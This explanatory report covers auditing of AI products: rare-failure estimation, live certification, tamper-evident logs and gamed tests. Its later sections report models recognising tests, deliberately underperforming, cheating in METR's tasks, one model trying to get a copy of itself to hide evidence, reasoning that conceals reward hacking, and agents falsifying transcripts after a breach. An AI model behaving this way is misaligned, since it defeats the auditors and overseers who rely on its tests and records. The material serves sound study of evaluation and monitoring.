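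The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour changed more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this, and changes in what users ask may explain more. An auditor can separate the two causes to some extent by rerunning a fixed set of prompts alongside each new sample of conversations. If the failure rate rises only in the new conversations, users are probably asking for different things, but if it also rises on the fixed prompts, the product has probably changed.

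Privacy limits what these samples can cover. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details automatically. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Someone planning a crime may be more likely than other users to choose a temporary chat, so the rates could understate misuse.

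Outside auditors usually cannot see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They regenerated the last answer in each of about 100,000 chats and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. For three recent models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. By the rule of three, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of answers.

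WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools, which people seldom used with chatbots in 2023. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages. An estimate that is off by a factor of three cannot show whether a product meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 unless the product's rate is far from that limit.

An auditor could instead run its own grader inside the company and take away only the totals. The company would first have to commit to its full set of conversations, as with the spot checks of cryptographic proofs.

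### Estimating failures too rare to observe

For the most dangerous failures, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failures nobody saw during development can become prominent once a model is widely used. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rates of failures that would probably never appear in an ordinary test.

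Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the fact that a request the model refuses today may still have a small chance of succeeding. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
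4. Extend the line to find the score that only 1 request in n would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

With 1,000 test requests, for example, the line might predict how dangerous the worst of 100,000 requests would be. The researchers tried this on requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider set of tests that forecast the single worst request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

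A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety decision, but a clean result on 900 requests would give no forecast. The method relies heavily on ten data points and assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, so it does not cover attackers who learn from their failures. To measure small probabilities efficiently, the researchers mostly calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful passage. This requires grey-box access and misses other ways of giving the same help.

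Angell and colleagues focus on estimating the probability that each request produces a harmful answer. They first showed that testing a request only once can miss harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

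Their method avoids most of this sampling by using an unsafe copy of the model. The researchers alter the copy's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

In this formula, k is the number of answers drawn from the unsafe copy, P and Q are the probabilities that the original and the copy would write answer xᵢ, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It requires the model's weights, so only the developer or an auditor with white-box access could apply it to a closed model. The researchers tested it on single requests to fairly small models that do not reason before answering.

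Other researchers try to measure even lower rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It splits a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, so six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful answers to prove a lower bound on their probability, whereas ordinary sampling usually can't prove a bound above zero.

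Such estimates are hard to check because nobody can run enough ordinary trials to confirm a rate of 1 in a billion. Researchers can compare the methods on less rare events, but common ways of scoring estimates fail when a method returns exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a score that handles zeros and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Underestimates are usually worse for safety, since they could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

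## Keeping audit conclusions up to date

An audit conclusion can come with its own expiry terms. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, each finding stays valid only while its assumptions hold, and auditors recheck it at a pace that suits its subject:

- Once or twice a year, auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and security.
- After a release, a training run or a serious incident, they check whether the company applied its safeguards and made sound decisions about risk.
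- Software continuously monitors whatever can change within hours, such as the product's settings, its answers and how people use it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest live certification, in which a company keeps a current record of the assumptions behind each certificate and warns auditors of coming changes. After a material change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has completed a review. They also suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker listing each company's auditor and latest audit conclusions.

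Auditors can keep their conclusions current without constantly rerunning every test. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of its dependencies. The evidence is reviewed when it expires or a dependency changes, whichever comes first. The expiry date matters because a finding can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, for example when users start asking for different things or an attacker publishes a new jailbreak. Tests can also become outdated, so Reuel and colleagues ask test developers to state in advance what would warrant a redesign, such as test questions leaking into training data.

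### One product over three months

Suppose that on 1 March an auditor certifies the imaginary chatbot from earlier sections. The certificate contains five findings, each with its own conditions. Over the next three months the developer edits the system prompt, adds a web search tool and replaces the model.

| Finding | Conditions | 24 March: prompt edited | 20 April: search added | 18 May: model replaced |
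|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone refuses 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests | Model weights | Stands | Stands | Lapses |
| The product gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | Model, prompt, filters, tools, routing | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| A filter catches 95% of dangerous messages from users | Filter version | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| The servers protect the weights to a stated standard | Servers and access rules; six months | Stands | Stands | Stands if the new weights are on the same servers |
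| A safety officer approves every release | Release policy; twelve months | Stands | Stands | Stands |

The March edit is a one-line instruction to give shorter answers. The auditor reruns the product test with fresh requests and issues a new finding three days later. The old finding is still true of the product up to 24 March, so the auditor keeps it on record with an end date. But for three days customers used a version that nobody had tested. The developer could have avoided this gap by giving the auditor the new prompt before releasing it.

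Repeating the same test in April is not enough, because none of its requests would expose the chatbot to a new risk: web pages with hidden instructions. *R-BED* treats an improvement like the search tool as creating a revised claim that needs its own tests, so the auditor adds tasks that use the tool. The filter finding still holds for messages that users type, but it does not cover text from web pages.

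The findings about the model and the product both lapse in May. The filter finding still holds because this filter reads only users' messages. If it read the chatbot's answers, the auditor would have to test it again, since the new model might word harmful answers differently. The governance finding does not lapse with any of the three changes, but the auditor can check it against each one. If the safety officer never approved the new prompt, the finding is false.

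Software can do much of this sorting by fingerprinting the weights, prompt, filters, tool list and routing rules, comparing each with the certified version, and flagging every finding that depends on a changed part. If the system prompt includes today's date, the software has to fingerprint the template rather than the filled-in prompt, or the product finding would lapse each time the date changed.

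### What counts as a material change

Under the certificate above, any edit to the prompt counts as material, so correcting a spelling mistake would suspend the main finding, but a looser rule could let a harmful change through. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds, but Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement yet on what should trigger a new AI certification.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied the closely related question of when an altered model becomes a new one. An assessor can compare the behaviour of the two versions directly, through their overall abilities or their answers to individual questions. It takes less effort to use a proxy, such as how much data or computing power the developer used for fine-tuning.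 The researchers found no objective cut-off for either approach and left the choice to policymakers.

Proxies can mislead in both directions. A developer might move a model to entirely different hardware without affecting its answers, but one line added to Claude Code's system prompt caused a 3% drop on a test. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% of cases before the update to 10.8% after it.

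A sensible threshold also depends on the finding. If the chatbot gives 0.2 harmful answers per 1,000 requests, an edit that adds 0.1 leaves it well within its limit of 1. The same edit would push the rate over the limit if it were already 0.95. Ten such edits would together raise the rate from 0.2 to 1.2, though each version would look much like the one before. The auditor therefore has to compare each version with the certified one. Measuring such small differences requires a very large sample.

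Aviation regulators already take account of accumulated changes. *Changes to Type Certificates* (eCFR) sets out the US federal rules for changing approved aircraft designs. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and nearly all other changes are major. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also decides whether a change is "significant", considering it together with all relevant earlier changes. If it is, the changed parts generally have to meet current rules instead of older ones. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI.

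Certificates for individual aircraft are also conditional. Under eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*, a standard airworthiness certificate normally has no end date, but it lasts only while maintenance and alterations follow the rules. A certificate for an experimental research aircraft expires after three years at most.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a stricter aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use in certification. If only a tool's environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one, or the approval lapses. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must renew the approval, but an impact analysis can show which earlier findings still hold. A change of any size matters only if it affects the link between the tool's output and the aims of certification.

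Zietsman wants the same default for system prompts and similar documents, which now tend to stay in force until someone replaces them. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the change. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may update AI systems far more often than manufacturers update products in other regulated industries, and that the effects of these updates may be subtle or gradual.

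Information security has dealt with frequent updates for longer. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to require providers to request permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this rule as one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate versions of their services for the government. A strict approval rule for AI could similarly leave auditors certifying a special version that few people use.

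Providers can now notify agencies instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into types with different deadlines:

| Type of change | Example | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that uses federal data differently, for instance by training on it | 30 and 10 business days before the change, then within 5 business days of finishing and of checking it |

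A change that would move a service into a different certification class requires a new assessment.

These categories suit FedRAMP's main purpose, which is to protect government data. They would be too lenient for claims about behaviour, because a new model could change every answer and customers might not hear of it for two weeks. But the longest notice period would be hard for an AI company to meet for ordinary updates. Anthropic made all three changes that harmed Claude Code within about six weeks, which is about as long as the 30 business days' notice that FedRAMP requires before a single transformative change.

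European law calls certain changes to high-risk AI systems "substantial modifications", but exempts changes the provider planned for in its original assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how further training will change a model, so this exemption may be hard to use for language models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises the further problem that agents that keep learning from their users can change without anyone releasing an update.

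### Tamper-evident logs

Live certification depends on an accurate record of what changed and when. The developer usually keeps this record and may have a reason to alter it. For example, the developer could hide the three days without a valid test by changing the recorded date of the March prompt edit from the 24th to the 27th.

A tamper-evident log exposes this kind of edit. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which each entry contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the one before:

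hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The first entry has no earlier fingerprint to copy, so it uses a fixed starting value. The chatbot's log might have four entries, for the certificate, the prompt edit, the search tool and the new model. If the developer changes the date in the second entry, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in the third. A checking program recalculates the fingerprints in order and reports the first mismatch.

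A developer that controls the whole log could also recalculate all the later fingerprints. *AuditWeave* (2026), which proposes a log for AI-assisted work, notes that preventing this requires storing the latest fingerprint outside the developer's control. If the developer sends it to the auditor every evening, a rewritten log will no longer match the fingerprint the auditor holds. The same check detects a truncation attack, in which somebody deletes the newest entries. Entries made since the last fingerprint was sent remain unprotected.

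To check one entry in a chain, the auditor may have to recalculate thousands of others. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach arranged the fingerprints in a tree, like the Merkle tree used for spot checks of cryptographic proofs. About 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, are then enough to prove that an entry is present in a log of a million. Their system could log more than 1,750 events a second.

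A tree also lets an auditor confirm that a developer has only added entries to a log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a design for public logs of website security certificates, gives an example with seven entries. The auditor already holds k, the top fingerprint from when the log had four entries, and the developer supplies l, a fingerprint of the three new entries. If hashing k and l together produces the new top fingerprint, the first four entries have not changed. A proof of this kind needs at most 21 fingerprints for a log of a million entries.

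A dishonest developer could still keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to customers. Each log would pass these checks, so the people who receive fingerprints need to compare them.

### False entries and missing events

If the developer enters the wrong date on the day of the edit, the log will preserve the wrong date. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) shows that a false record can pass every mechanical check, and that one checking program accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits were all blank. The paper also cites a survey by Chappidi et al. of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing.

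To detect omissions, an auditor needs a second record that somebody else writes. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of a company that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window. The mail server recorded the delivery, but the approval server has no approval for it. Under the company's policy, only the approval server's approval counts, so this email contradicts the claim. For another email, the approval server's log for that hour is missing. Zhao classes that case as undecidable, because a missing record is not evidence that the company followed its policy.

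For the chatbot, the auditor's own tests can serve as the second record. If a test for model substitution detects a change on 2 May and the log has no entry for that day, either the test gave a false alarm or the developer left the change out of the log.

Developers can also prevent unrecorded changes. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes software that blocks an AI agent's action until it has safely stored a record of the decision. A developer's release software could likewise block a new system prompt until the log entry exists. This would not stop an engineer who could change the prompt without using that software.

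### Documents and incidents tied to versions

System prompts need version records most, because developers often rewrite them at short notice to fix a problem. Neumann and colleagues report that some providers publish their prompts but most keep them secret. A secret prompt can still have a version number and a published commitment, so an auditor who reads it in private can confirm that it matches the logged version. Many products combine the model developer's instructions with those of the business that sells the product. Each company may see only part of the other's instructions, so both need to keep records. Each version's record should also link to its test results.

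Release software can write much of this documentation. According to Nirujan and colleagues, it can record the data sources, training settings, software components and test results. It can then export the results of its checks in OSCAL, a standard machine-readable format. Another program could compare the new record with the certificate and flag the affected findings.

People still have to explain their judgements, such as why they considered a change immaterial. Brandes argues that this explanation should state which rule they applied, who made the decision, what its limits are and how somebody can challenge it. They should write the explanation when they make the decision, because a reader cannot tell a later explanation from an excuse.

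An incident report can be grounds for reopening a finding even if the product has not changed, depending on what the finding claims. A single stolen copy of the weights contradicts a claim that nobody can run the model without its filters, but a claim that 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful already allows for some harmful answers, so one more does not contradict it. Each finding should therefore list the kinds of incident that would suspend it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that regulators could suspend or revoke after a serious incident, or after discovering that the evidence was inaccurate. A public log would show each decision, so that insurers, regulators and customers would all see the same status.

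### Cost, alarm fatigue and small developers

Keeping a certificate current can take a lot of work. If the developer edits the prompt twice a week and the auditor reruns a test of about 3,000 requests after each edit, the test will use roughly 310,000 requests a year. If the AI grader flags 33 answers per test, people will have to read about 3,400 flagged answers a year. These figures cover only one type of behaviour. Combining the edits into a single weekly release would halve both figures.

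Frequent alerts also cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention. FedRAMP tells providers not to send notices about routine changes, and it is moving from monthly paperwork to quarterly reviews. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn auditors against overreacting to changes. Routine changes are harder to identify in advance for AI products. A developer could log every change and run an automatic test, but alert the auditor only if the results shift by more than chance would explain.

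Urgent fixes need an exception. If a new jailbreak is spreading, the developer should update its filters immediately, and the risk of losing a certificate should not delay the update. FedRAMP lets providers make emergency changes without advance notice, as long as they submit the required notices and complete any necessary assessment afterwards.

Small developers have fewer people to do this work. FedRAMP observes that a small cloud service may go years without a transformative change, while the largest providers may make several a year. A small company that builds its chatbot on somebody else's model lacks this advantage, because every change to the model also changes its product. It can reduce the work by choosing a fixed version of the model, relying on the supplier's certificate for findings about the model alone, and testing only the complete product. It still depends on the supplier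 to notice and report any changes or bugs in that version.

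## When tests are gamed or recognised

An audit result can be precise, current and statistically sound but still misrepresent the product. The developer may have prepared for the test, or the model may recognise it and behave differently. Auditors often look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but training can make that reasoning less informative.

### Preparing for the test

A developer that trains a model on test questions raises its score without making it more capable. This can happen by accident, because test questions circulate on the web and developers collect much of their training data there. Researchers call the problem contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the questions and would get a fraction p of the rest right, its expected score is

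score = c + (1 − c)p

Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind and has memorised 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. An auditor can look for contamination by writing 1,000 new questions of the same difficulty. If the score falls to 60%, the drop is nearly four times as large as chance typically produces. With only 100 questions in each set, chance could easily explain the same drop. The auditor also has to be sure that the new questions are not harder, because harder questions would make an honest developer look guilty.

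Nobody outside the companies knows how common contamination is in the leading models, because none of the developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed it.

Developers can also choose favourable settings. Suppose a developer tries ten ways of prompting a model, each on a separate sample of 500 questions, and all ten would score 60% in the long run. The best of the ten results will average about 63.4% by luck alone. Pre-registration prevents this selection. On tests of dangerous abilities, a low or unchanged score is the favourable result, as with the virology test whose easier format hid the difference between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

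A developer could also show auditors a system that behaves better than the one customers use. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, cite two disputes over research on Facebook. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with them through a programme called Social Science One. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of its effects on polarisation. In both cases the researchers' evidence did not reliably reflect the ordinary service, though neither dispute proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that auditors usually have to give a company notice of an audit, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

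### Why predictable audits fail

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied this problem mathematically for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving loans. Their auditor measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

μ = P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 0)

The company passes if μ is zero. A company could fake this by altering its answers, so the auditor also checks whether the answers are plausible, using prior knowledge of how a genuine system would behave.

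The central result is a proof that a company can always pass both checks if it knows the auditor's prior knowledge. The company then knows which sets of answers count as fair and which ones the auditor would consider plausible. As long as at least one set is both, the company can give those answers to the auditor and keep making different decisions for its customers. A public dataset therefore cannot protect an audit against a company that manipulates its answers.

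A private set of labelled examples restores some protection. Suppose a lender approves 60 of the 100 men in an audit and 40 of the 100 women, so μ is 0.20. To appear fair, it has to change at least 20 of the answers it sends to the auditor. The auditor has secretly labelled all 200 applicants with the right decision, and the lender's real system disagrees with 20 of these labels. If the lender changes 20 answers, of which 18 had matched the labels and two had not, disagreements rise to 20 + 18 − 2 = 36. An auditor who tolerates at most 30 would catch the lender.

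The protection is only partial, because the lender can still make as few changes as possible and hope to stay within the tolerance. This is more likely to work if the auditor's own labels are already close to a fair set of answers, since the altered answers then look normal. The auditor can catch more manipulation by lowering the tolerance, but the guarantees assume that an honest company always falls within it. In practice, an auditor who sets the tolerance too low could accuse a company whose system is merely inaccurate.

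The analysis also assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the company receives all the questions at once and knows they come from an audit. Manipulation is harder if the questions arrive one at a time among ordinary requests. For the claim that a chatbot gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, hiding the questions this way probably matters more than keeping labels secret, because a compliant chatbot could plausibly handle every dangerous request safely, so perfect answers would not look suspicious.

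### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort a test without any help from its developer. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 5 in 1,000 dangerous requests in ordinary use. It recognises 90% of an auditor's requests as tests and answers all of those safely. The rate the auditor measures is

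0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005

or 0.5 in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate and low enough to support the claim. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model could create the same false impression by deliberately doing badly.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than in chats.

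*EvalDetectBench* (2026) updates this approach with newer and more varied material. A model reads a transcript and answers a question about whether it comes from a test. The researchers repeat this with different questions, chosen separately for each model, and combine the answers into an estimated probability that the transcript comes from a test. The collection contains 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including chats that volunteers contributed.

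The mix of transcripts can skew studies of whether models recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, about 76% of the test transcripts are chats, against 56% of those from real use. A model that labelled every chat a test and every coding session real would be right about 62% of the time without recognising anything else. *EvalDetectBench* separates chats from agents' coding work so that others can compare transcripts of the same kind, and lets users replace the transcripts as tests and products change.

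Both studies relied on asking the model directly whether it was looking at a test. A correct answer may not show that the model makes this distinction during an ordinary task, when nobody asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examined activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of these numbers, on 200 prompts from real conversations and 200 from tests. The probes separated the two groups in every model, whatever its size or design. They worked to some extent even on models that had received only basic training, and much better after the next stage, in which developers train a model on example answers.

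The models rarely mentioned the difference. The researchers collected 3,000 responses from each of six models and had an AI judge score them from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for changing strategy because of it. More than 93.9% of the responses scored 0. An auditor who counts only explicit mentions of a test could therefore miss most of the cases in which a model has recognised one. However, a probe that separates test prompts from real ones may partly be detecting differences in style or subject, so its success does not prove that a model has recognised a test.

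### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts a measurement only if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI has published examples in which a model's reasoning suggests that it does. In one, a model told not to use code for its calculations considered doing so anyway and whether this could be detected, then decided to comply because its use of code would be visible. In another, on a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, the model considered whether hidden tests would run on its answer. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such reasoning affects what a model does.

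Experiments that alter a model's activations can provide stronger evidence. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into how models work internally, cites Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the experiments. This suggests that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them.

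*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers translated the model's activations into text and found cases in which it appeared to believe it was being tested but did not mention this in anything it wrote. Google also addresses the problem in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

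### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating during a test can make the result impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to raise a score. On METR's standard setup for running agents, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

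The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and produces a figure far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

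METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore get different results from the same model even if they counted cheating the same way. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as honest success under all three methods.

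METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts to hide it, OpenAI would probably also notice more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported an incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

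Under this argument, both good and bad behaviour can be grounds for worry, but an evaluator can distinguish a better model from a more secretive one by examining how the developer trained it. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoided penalising the model's written reasoning, monitored internal use extensively and shared what it found. A test of the finished model before release would not reveal whether a company had done any of this.

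### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Many auditors and developers rely on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to detect cheating and evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning works far better than watching only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

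Written reasoning was never a complete account of how a model reaches its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes a test with pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one production model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning.

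Training can make a model's written reasoning much less reliable. Google discovered this when it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly, to the reasoning itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results from Google's report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

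If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end. Hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only slightly, from 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Somebody monitoring only the wording would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

The run was small, and the model was not part of any product. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's earlier paper *CoT Monitoring* had also found that strong training pressure on the reasoning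 led models to hide reward hacking.

A model's reasoning may become less informative even when developers do not train it directly. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, reports that models penalised only for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar effect from a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. With this penalty, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

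More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This difficulty matters most when a harmful action looks ordinary. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) covers research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to the harm.

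A model can also tamper with the record. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the message board the agents had used. The agents had looked for ways to alter or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

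Reading the agents' reasoning would still have helped. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the company's current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running at the time. A company can guard against tampering by storing transcripts where the agents can't reach them and using the kind of tamper-evident log that auditors use to check a developer's records.

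### Private questions, realistic tests and live traffic

An auditor can reduce contamination by keeping test questions private, but a developer that runs its own service can save the questions it receives and later train on them. To guard against this, the auditor can use each question only once, or run the test in a secure enclave that hides the questions from the developer. Keeping questions private also makes the test harder for other researchers to assess. One compromise is to publish the questions after retiring them.

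Keeping questions private does not help if they still look like a test. An auditor can measure this by mixing test transcripts with real ones and checking whether models can tell them apart, as in *EvalDetectBench*. If they can, the auditor can use more natural requests and more convincing files and tools. Even if they can't, a later model may notice clues that these models missed. Realism is especially difficult in tests of agents, which may need a simulated company with plausible emails, accounts and software.

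An auditor who compares test results with live traffic does not need tests that perfectly imitate real use. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave harmful answers to 0.5 in 1,000 test requests and 5 in 1,000 dangerous requests from users. In samples of 3,000 each, the auditor would expect one or two harmful answers from the test and about 15 from live traffic. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance if the true rates were equal. Tests for model substitution would not reveal this problem, because the same model produced both sets of answers.

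A gap between the two rates does not prove that the model recognised the test, since users may ask harder questions. OpenAI's method reduces this difference in questions by regenerating the last answer in real conversations. But dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, and privacy rules may make many conversations unavailable. Live traffic also reveals dangerous behaviour only after users have encountered it, so it can't replace testing before release.

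### Reading a model's internal activity

Auditors with white-box access can look for evidence in the activations instead of relying on what the model writes. A probe is cheap to run but detects only the property it was built for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. The method uses two copies of the model under study and works as follows:

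1. The researchers record an activation from the model.
2. The first copy writes a description of it in ordinary language.
3. The second copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the first copy learns to include more of it. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. They could reveal, for example, what the model had inferred about a user's gender or occupation. AI agents given the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

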